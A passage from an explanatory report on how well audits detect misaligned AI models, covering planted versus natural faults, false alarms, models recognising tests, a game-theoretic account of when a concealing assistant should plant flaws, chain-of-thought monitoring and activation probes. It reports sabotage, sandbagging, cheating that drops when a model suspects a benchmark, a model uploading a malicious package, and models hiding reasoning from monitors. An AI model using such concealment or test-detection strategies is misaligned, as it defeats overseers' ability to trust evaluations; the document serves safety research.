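A developer wants to know how often the test would catch a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training, but planted faults could be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. Training can also leave odd traces in the output. When Treutlein and colleagues gave one of the models they had trained to sabotage the words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's code. They suspect that such prompts may fail on a model that became a saboteur in a more realistic way.

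Planted faults may also be harder to find than faults that arise on their own. The team that built the sandbagging models knew roughly what the auditors would try. It also trained the models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to work out a strategy in their chain of thought, where auditors might have read it. As Taylor and colleagues note, a model that sandbags for its own reasons could be easier to detect because it reasons about what it is doing, or harder because it can adapt to the auditors.

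Planted faults also bypass the checks that developers make during training. Anthropic confirmed that its training monitors flag the data it used to create the memory-file fault, so a natural fault from similar data might have been found before the audit. Developers correct the faults they notice, so the natural faults left in a finished model are those that earlier checks missed. Those checks often resemble the audit, so the audit may miss the same faults. Anthropic similarly expects misaligned behaviour that appears during training and survives it to be more careful or covert than behaviour that never came up. Researchers usually plant a fault after most of this filtering, so planted faults include obvious ones that ordinary training would have removed. A catch rate measured on planted faults is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

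The controls also probably don't conceal their faults as well as a capable model could. The saboteurs had no training in concealment. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that only the exercise by Marks and colleagues had gone to great lengths to make the fault hard to find. Anthropic had not fully repeated its tests on models as capable as its best ones, which it considers the most likely to evade detection. Auditors did worse when researchers worked on concealment, as in the sandbagging contest and on the *AuditBench* models trained more strongly against confession. Both results suggest that the catch rate for a model skilled at concealment is lower than most published figures.

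Seth and Sankarapu go further and argue that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that hides an aim throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without one. This is correct if the model hides its aim perfectly, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1. But how well a model hides its aims is an empirical question. One of the saboteurs was asked to deploy another model without permission. It considered whether the request was a test and then refused, as a benign model should, but its chain of thought mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. Controls like this can show that some models hide their aims badly, but not that all models do.

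Researchers could count how many natural faults their methods miss instead of extrapolating from planted ones, but they learn of a miss only if somebody finds the fault later. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests and found break-ins at three organisations. In September, it reported that this search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An exercise with planted faults would not reveal a failure to search the right transcripts if its organisers gave the auditors every transcript they needed.

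Controls are still worth using. Even if they are easier to catch than natural faults, a missed control is informative, because an audit that overlooks an easy fault will probably overlook a harder one of the same kind. Controls also show developers what to fix in an audit. The exercise with the saboteurs showed that averaging hid the evidence and that reading the highest-scoring conversations recovered it.

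Measuring the catch rate and then lowering it is better than guessing it. An assessor who suspects that natural faults are twice as hard to find as planted ones can halve the better battery's rate from 80% to 40%. A clean result then reduces the probability of misalignment from 10% to 6.6%, which is still evidence, though much weaker than before. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which ones future models will resemble.

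### False alarms on benign models

A test can achieve a high catch rate by flagging nearly everything. If the better battery still caught 80% of misaligned models but flagged half of the benign ones, 20 misaligned models and 450 benign ones would pass. The probability of misalignment after a clean result would then be 4.3%, compared with 2.3% when the false-alarm rate was 5%. The effect on flags would be much greater, with a flag raising the probability from 10% to only 15% instead of 64%. Kaur's formula implies that at a false-alarm rate of 80%, neither result would change the probability.

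In the first phase of the sandbagging contest, one of the two sandbaggers passed and none of the three benign models did, so passing, if anything, suggested sandbagging. As Taylor and colleagues say, five models are too few to establish a rate. But the contest does show how a benign model can be mistaken for a sandbagger. One of the benign models was a small Llama with added layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large one. It scored poorly for its apparent size, and the auditors were 95% confident that it was sandbagging.

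*AuditBench* could not measure false alarms, because every model in it had a planted fault. Its agent also knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. If an auditor made ten guesses about a real model and one was correct, someone would still have to investigate and dismiss the other nine. If the model were benign, all ten would be wrong.

A deeper reason why reports seldom give a false-alarm rate is that researchers have no way to make a model they know to be benign, although they can make one they know to be faulty. Taylor and colleagues settled for rules, such as a limit of five percentage points on how far a benign model's scores could fall, because nobody could reliably tell lost ability from hidden ability. The benign models in the other exercises also had faults. One in the saboteur exercise gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. When Anthropic audited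 its four realistically trained models, a brief review also found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, though to a lesser degree. If a test flags such a model, the flag may be a false alarm or may reveal a real fault.

Testing ordinary released models does not give a reliable rate either, because auditors adjust their scenarios until a model fails. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warns that its estimated failure rates are rough because the researchers tailored many scenarios to particular models. A lower rate in another model may mean only that nobody had found the version of a scenario that would make it fail.

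Investigating flags also changes both rates. Developers rarely abandon a model as soon as it is flagged. They investigate, and often decide that the behaviour has an innocent explanation, as the auditor of the saboteurs would have had to do with the warning signs in the benign models. Suppose this follow-up dismisses nine in ten of the better battery's false alarms but also a quarter of its correct flags. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the catch rate from 80% to 60%. A model that is still flagged after the follow-up now has a 93% probability of being misaligned. But a model cleared by either the battery or the follow-up has a 4.3% probability, nearly twice the 2.3% for a model that the battery did not flag. To measure the rates that matter for a release, a developer has to put the planted models through the follow-up too, with staff who do not know which models were planted.

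## When the model can tell that it is being tested

A planted model can measure a test's catch rate only for models that would react to the test in the same way. A concealing model that recognises every test reacts like a benign one, so a clean result is no evidence about whether such a model is present.

### Two hypotheses with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, stated this problem as a theorem. If two kinds of model would behave identically in every situation a test contains, the test cannot distinguish them, however often the evaluator repeats it, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

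Formally, a hypothesis *θ* about a model fixes its policy, π_*θ*(*a* | *x*, *z*). This is the probability that the model takes action *a* after an exchange *x*, given a cue *z*. A cue is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as a stock phrase in its instructions. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of exchanges.
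- A model's policy can depend on the cue.
- There are two hypotheses, *θ* and *θ*′, whose policies agree on all the tested exchanges and differ elsewhere.

Then for every possible set of test results *D*,

P(*D* | *θ*) = P(*D* | *θ*′)

The proof starts from the probability of a transcript, which is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's moves, averaged over the cues that might appear in the test. The evaluator's moves follow the same rules under both hypotheses, and the third assumption makes the model's moves equally probable too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the transcript does not change the prior odds between the two hypotheses.

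The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If we grant that assumption, the conclusion would hold even for models that could not recognise a test, just as it holds for green and grue emeralds. More tests of the same kind do not help because each new test also contains the cue.

Santos-Grueiro simulated an agent crossing a grid with lava tiles. Every test layout had visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. One policy avoided the lava regardless of guardrails, and another took risky shortcuts when guardrails were sparse. In 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

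To show that a language model can hold such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to answer "refuse" when its instructions said it was under evaluation and "comply" when they said it was deployed. With the instructions used in training, it chose the right label for every new prompt. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the instructions, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). It gave no valid label in two thirds of cases, and all but one of the labels it did give were "refuse". The model had learned the wording of the instructions rather than the concept of a test, so an evaluator who reworded them would soon have noticed a problem.

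Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless or that well-behaved models are deceptive. The paper argues that we cannot rely on training's preference for simple policies to prevent the switch, because a small amount of ordinary training was enough to produce it. This conclusion is too strong, because the training examples taught the switch directly. The experiment shows that a model can learn the switch, but not that a model would learn it without such examples. The theorem also leaves open how probable *θ*′ was to begin with.

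A second result limits how far behaviour can differ when the cues are weak. Let *V* be the largest possible difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in use. Let *I* be the information the cues carry about which of the two the model is in, measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69), with tests and real use equally likely beforehand. Then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

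For example, if a model can guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is in a test or in use, instead of 50%, *I* is about 0.02. Any behaviour can then be at most 20 percentage points more common in use than in tests. This limit does not rule out rare harm. If 1% of real tasks contained a sign that no test did, *I* would be only about a sixth as large, yet a model could pass every test and cause harm in each of those tasks.

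### A floor under the likelihood ratio

An assessor does not usually compare a benign model with a perfectly concealing one alone. Suppose that a share *h* of misaligned models conceal perfectly, which means they produce clean results exactly as often as benign models do. Their likelihood ratio is 1 for any series of clean results. For the other misaligned models, the ratio is some number *r* that testing can push towards zero. The overall ratio is the weighted average:

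likelihood ratio = *h* × 1 + (1 − *h*) × *r* ≥ *h*

No series of clean results, however long, can bring the likelihood ratio below *h*.

In the running example, 100 of every 1,000 models are misaligned. The better battery flagged ten of these 100 no more often than benign models (five concealing models and five of the "unknown other" kind), so *h* is 10%. On average, 855 benign models pass the battery, along with 9.5 of these ten and 10.5 of the other 90 misaligned models. About 812 benign models, nine of the ten and one of the 90 also pass a second, independent battery, so the probability that a model that passes both is misaligned is about 1.25%. A developer who assumed the two batteries were independent for every misaligned model would expect only four of the 100 to pass both, and would put the probability at 0.5%.

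| Clean batteries | Probability of misalignment if the batteries are independent for all misaligned models | Probability if 10% conceal perfectly | Share of the remaining misaligned models that conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.25% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.12% | 98% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.1% | 100% |

The two probabilities agree after one battery because both assume a catch rate of 80%, so a developer cannot tell from that rate alone which column applies. The probabilities differ only when the developer multiplies results from more than one battery.

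To claim a probability below one in a thousand, the developer needs *h* to be below 0.9%. The developer would need some reason other than clean results to believe that fewer than one misaligned model in 111 conceals perfectly.

The floor also applies to different kinds of tests combined. Suppose a developer runs a honeypot test, an automated audit, a red-team campaign and two benchmarks, and a clean result on each has a likelihood ratio of 0.21. If the tests were independent, the five ratios would multiply to about 0.0004, or 11 bits of evidence. But a model that follows a single rule, such as "behave well unless this is certainly not a test", passes all five for the same reason. If a tenth of misaligned models follow that rule successfully, the five tests together can provide at most 3.3 bits, of which the first provides 2.2. A sixth test would add much evidence only if it could catch a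 model that follows the rule.

### How often models notice

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and OpenAI published an early experiment on this problem in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned being tested in its chain of thought, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

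In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found the same awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. It also acknowledges that models may understand their monitoring better than the researchers think, which would weaken the evidence that they cannot exploit its gaps.

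Researchers can look for unspoken awareness by reading a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, and the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

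OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports that the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi thinks the similar scores suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, but it depends on whether the extra awareness made the model look better, and the increase in awareness alone does not establish that.

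OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats a model's awareness that it is being tested as something that can bias estimates of misbehaviour upward or downward. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily spot artificial data, inconsistent output from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response.

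### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model that notices a test may behave exactly as it would have anyway. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask for this, advising Claude to act as if the consequences may be real while allowing it to say that it suspects a test. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for saying little about how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

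OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The models mentioned that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what people usually fear, since models that were concealing bad behaviour should have done better in the test.

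The likely reason is that in many runs the model misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly concluded that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, which makes sense because the right response to a planted instruction is to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

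The match between test and real cases was approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the study shows that evaluators can't tell how misleading test results are by counting how often a model mentions tests. In this study, awareness seems to have made the models look worse than they were, so an evaluator who ignored it would have raised false alarms.

Other results are more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the runs are independent, a test of ten runs would miss Fable 5.2's cheating less than 2% of the time without the added line, but 48% of the time with it.

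peralice describes the work as tentative, since it took a couple of days and tried the added line on a single environment. The motive is also unclear. A model might cheat less because it wants to hide its cheating, or because it reads the line as a hint that cheating is unwelcome. For the evaluator, though, the loss is the same under either explanation. Fable 5.2 had cheated very little on peralice's other honeypots, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary coding task that nobody had designed as a trap.

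Experiments on a model's internals also suggest that awareness of being tested can cause good behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

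### Concealment can fail

To conceal its plans, a model has to recognise the test, work out what the evaluator wants to see, produce it, and keep the plans out of any text the evaluator reads. It can fail at any of these steps. In many of the runs that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the model failed to work out what the evaluator wanted to see, although those models were not known to be trying to conceal anything. The small Llama model failed to recognise the test when the wording changed.

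*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exchange with Claude 3.7 that shows how hard the second step can be. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In text its evaluators could read, it planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the real test was whether it would cheat, and gave the right answers.

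Imperfect concealment removes the floor, because each test then has some chance of catching a concealing model. But the probability of misalignment can still fall slowly. Suppose the ten concealing models in the running example pass each battery 90% of the time, while benign ones pass 95% of the time. Each clean result then multiplies the odds of concealment by about 0.95. It takes 13 independent clean batteries to halve those odds, and about 45 to bring the overall probability of misalignment down to one in a thousand.

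The known cases of clumsy concealment are also a biased sample, because they include only the attempts that failed. A developer can use these failures to argue that *h* was small for last year's model, but needs new evidence for this year's.

### What a model does when it cannot be sure

A model that cannot tell whether it is being tested takes a risk every time it misbehaves. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study how this risk affects the model's behavior. They assume only that an AI system acts as if it had chosen the policy that best serves some aim, not that it has desires.

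In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never plants a security flaw. People then use it for 10,000 tasks. The company starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks, it would almost never pass, so passing would reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that could always recognise a test would plant flaws only after release, so passing would leave the probability at 50%.

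The interesting case is a perfect set of tests, which the assistant cannot distinguish from real tasks or remember afterwards. It has to use the same probability *p* of planting a flaw everywhere. If it gains one point for each flaw planted in real use and nothing otherwise, its expected gain is

(1 − *p*)^1,000 × *p* × 10,000

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing all the tests. The product is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. At that value, the assistant passes 37% of the time and, if released, plants about ten flaws.

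A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.37 and lowers the company's estimated probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to 27%. This is weaker evidence than the better battery provides, even though there are 1,000 tests and none of them is recognisable. But the tests have made a misaligned assistant behave well in 999 of every 1,000 tasks. In this model, running more tests improves the assistant's behaviour without making misalignment easier to detect. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would still pass 37% of the time, but it would plant only about one flaw.

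The result depends heavily on how much the assistant gains from behaving well, which Kovařík and colleagues set at zero for simplicity. If the assistant gained a thousandth as much from each honest task as from a planted flaw, their formula implies that it should never plant one. If it instead lost that much from each honest task, it would plant flaws about twice as often and the tests would catch it 86% of the time.

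Partial awareness can undo much of this. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that sometimes sees conclusive evidence of whether a task is real or a test. If real tasks often contain such evidence, the assistant can pass every test, however many there are, by misbehaving only when it is certain that a task is real. If tests are what often contain it, the assistant treats its absence as a sign that the task is real, and may then misbehave in one of the few tests it has failed to recognise.

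The table compares these cases. The last two rows apply the model to invented figures.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average flaws in 10,000 real tasks, if released |
|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 |
| Always recognises a test | 100% | 10,000 |
| Never recognises a test | 37% | 10 |
| Sees proof that the task is real in 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 |
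| Recognises 99% of tests, and no real tasks | 37% | 1,000 |

In the fourth row, waiting is the assistant's best policy as soon as proof appears in more than about one real task in 1,000. Adding tests only gives the assistant more reason to wait, because acting without proof becomes riskier. In the last row, the 990 tests that the assistant recognises have no effect, so the company is relying on the other ten.

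*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies the general problem of delegating a task to an AI system that may have conflicting aims. The person delegating can neither restrict the system's options nor punish it, but can simulate the task and keep the system from knowing whether a given task is real. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) reproduces, a tester who commits in advance to a testing procedure can both screen out misaligned systems and discipline the ones that get through. With enough tests, the tester can achieve either aim as fully as they like. Tests can still screen out misaligned systems without that commitment, or when the system has partial information about whether the task is real. But without commitment, tests help only if the system cannot recall whether it has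 already been tested.

Language models meet that last condition better than people would, because a model normally begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Memory files and published benchmarks that end up in training data make this less true. The codings of the game also omit some factors. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an assistant has no reason to hold back from harm that evaluators cannot detect. Their coding example also omits monitoring after release, which would give a misaligned assistant another reason to be careful.

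The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied sometimes mistook real work for a test, which is some evidence that real models are unsure whether they are being tested. This uncertainty should restrain a concealing model, but it may make a task-fixated one less restrained. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to a real registry after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. A developer who makes tests and real work indistinguishable therefore also has to teach models that suspecting a simulation does not excuse harmful behavior.

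### Building tests from real work

The obvious remedy is to remove the cues that reveal a test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and look to real conversations as a complement. Outside researchers can also use public conversations. Kumari reports that Anthropic starts some scenarios from transcripts of its staff's work and runs them on realistic infrastructure.

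After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and wrote adversarial tests based on what had gone wrong. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This finding links test results to behaviour outside the test, which is evidence that recognisable tests usually lack. But it covers only faults that someone had already seen.

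According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even when a simulation starts from a real conversation, inconsistent answers from its tools can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Another approach is to make the model less able to use the cues. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a companion paper, describes training models so that a simple classifier reading part of their internal activity could no longer easily tell a test from real use. The training reduced three planted faults, including insecure code that appeared only after a trigger, without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the classifier could still detect the cue after the bad behaviour had gone, and stronger training sometimes brought the behaviour back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such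 training makes concealment harder but cannot rule it out.

These methods help to the extent that they lower *h*. If more realistic tests caught half of the concealing models in the running example, *h* would fall from 10% to 5%, and the limit of endless testing would fall from 1.1% to about 0.55%. To claim that improvement, a developer would have to show that models which recognised the old tests do not recognise the new ones. Showing that the models mention tests less often would not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

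The situations that matter most for catastrophic harm are the hardest to make realistic. Transcripts of real work contain many blocked tasks and missing files, but few chances to disable a company's security or copy a model to an outside server, so evaluators usually have to invent them. A capable model may reason that a competent company would not leave such a chance open, and conclude that it is being tested.

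## What the model's reasoning and internals add, and how training can spoil them

A model that passes a safety test by hiding how it would otherwise behave does things a benign model doesn't need to do, such as recognising the test and working out what the evaluator wants to see. This may show up in its chain of thought or in its network's internal activity. An evaluator who can read either may be able to distinguish two models that behave identically.

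This evidence helps only if it differs between benign and concealing models. In the running example, 855 benign models and five concealing ones pass the better battery, a ratio of 171 to 1. Suppose a check on the models' reasoning flags 60% of concealing models and 5% of benign ones. About 812 benign models and two concealing ones pass this check too, and the ratio rises to 406 to 1. If the check flagged 5% of both kinds, the ratio would stay at 171 to 1, however much private material the evaluator had read.

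The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied a more general version of the problem. In its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, an AI system predicts that a set of sensors will show nothing wrong, either because nothing will be wrong or because someone will tamper with the sensors. ARC has looked for training methods that separate the two cases using only the fact that different mechanisms produce the same reassuring readings. People who inspect a model's reasoning or internals rely on a similar hope, that they can tell apart different mechanisms that produce the same good behaviour.

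### Why the reasoning text can be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading a model's chain of thought. The paper, which has about forty authors from AI companies, universities and other organisations, gives two reasons to expect the text to reveal bad intentions.

Language models sometimes need to write their reasoning down. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through the network's layers from first to last, so a result reached in the last layers can return to the first only if the model writes it down and reads it again. The model therefore has to write down part of any chain of reasoning that takes more steps than the layers allow.

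The other reason is habit, since models that learned from human writing tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Developers also usually reward only the final result, so training does less to make the reasoning look acceptable. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often stated their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

A clean chain of thought is good evidence against sabotage if the sabotage would need long calculation, because a saboteur would probably have to write some of it down. If the sabotage takes a single easy step, a saboteur's chain of thought could look as clean as a benign model's. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring gives no strong evidence of safety where a model does not need to think out loud. They add that even on a hard task, the incriminating part of the reasoning might not appear in the text.

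A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that it only needs to let an observer identify particular facts, such as whether the model's actions will cause harm. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning fully, but thinks that when a model needs the text to reason step by step, that reasoning will usually be legible. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer, so the original wording probably did not contain a private code.

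Even an openly stated belief can be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation, and a monitor that took this at face value would have recorded an honest mistake. But in its alignment assessment of the incident, Anthropic points out that the model had clear evidence it was on the real internet, and describes a tendency to disregard such evidence.

Korbak and colleagues warned that several changes could make a model's written reasoning less informative. With more reinforcement learning (training by reward), it could drift from readable English because nothing rewards readability. Rewarding the reasoning directly, for example for being short or inoffensive, could make it a worse guide to the model's decisions. Training the final answers to look good might have a similar effect, because the same network writes both. A new network design might also let a model reason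 at length without writing anything.

### Reasoning text in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, one leading model's reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes measuring this by having a second model answer a question about what Astra had done in a task, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it did not always close. On one set of health questions, a patient's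 opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion.

Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but the reason wasn't always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skillfully.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems rated at about 31 minutes of human work, while Sol had the same success rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute did not test whether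 Astra could evade a monitor.

OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. The model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. But it failed to hide reasoning that it needed to write down to solve a hard problem. Written reasoning therefore still seems necessary for some tasks, but for fewer than before.

Earlier research by OpenAI had suggested that training would reduce a model's control over its chain of thought. In one small open model, that control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Astra's control rose, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released Astra. The company was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that the network's design was not responsible.

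Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that can send information through the same layers several times before producing a token. They worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper, which listed new network designs among the threats.

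OpenAI released Astra partly because the model respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did in the company's alignment tests. That is evidence that Astra is less inclined to misbehave, whereas most of the evasion results show only what it can do when told to. But a model that is better at controlling its reasoning could also do better on alignment tests by hiding its thinking, so an assessor should give the improved scores less weight than the same scores from a model whose reasoning is easier to read. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

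### Training on the reasoning by accident

Developers can also spoil this evidence unintentionally by penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought, such as "Let's hack". This removes the evidence of hacking more reliably than it removes the hacking. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that models under strong pressure of this kind could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving.

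Anthropic says it tries to avoid such pressure, but a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a few scientific tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have affected their ability to keep secrets.

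It was not the first such case. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a smaller, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, and an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4 that seems to have resulted from unclear priorities. Redwood, which studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error. It suggests reading what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes were affected, this check would miss the error only about once in 4,200 attempts. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have missed it at least 99% of the time. Redwood also proposes changing only the reasoning in sample episodes and seeing whether the reward changes.

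The errors may have done only modest damage. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models do write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that this is mainly because training their answers also changes their reasoning, since the models do not distinguish sharply between the two. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety claims do not depend much on the chain of thought. The errors still matter to anyone weighing a safety claim, because training is complicated and a developer can be wrong about what it trained on. In this case, the developer was wrong about three models before anyone noticed.

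### Probes

A model's internal activity may reveal what its text leaves out. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the news site Transformer, reported that tools for reading Mythos Preview's internals found suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts, none of it stated in the reasoning text. The internals therefore contain information that the text lacks, but this doesn't show that the model is concealing anything, because a benign model can also notice a test.

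The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes as it works. Researchers collect activations from examples labelled, say, "honest" and "deceptive". The probe learns a weight for each number and raises a flag when the weighted sum is high enough.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to small open reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the model would refuse or comply. A probe did better than GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students, all of whom read the reasoning as text. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether an answer given up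 to 50 sentences later would be safe.

For the smallest model on one benchmark, the probe scored 69%, compared with 52% for the best text reader. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted-safe answers that were safe with the share of safe answers that were identified. Probes with the same F1 score can have different likelihood ratios. About 27% of the answers in this test were safe. At that rate, a probe that catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 40% of safe ones would score 69%, and a clean reading from it would have a likelihood ratio of 0.08. A probe that catches 74% and wrongly flags 10% would also score 69%, but the likelihood ratio would be 0.29. The probe in the study was also predicting visible behaviour, since anyone could have recognised an unsafe answer once the model had written it.

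Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research came closer to testing for concealment in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, a probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

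Taken at face value, those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 or less for a clean reading, which is much stronger evidence than the better battery's 0.21. But the 1% false-alarm rate came from chats unrelated to deception. An assessor needs the rate for honest answers about suspicious share trades, which might set off the probe far more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

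### Examples that nobody can label

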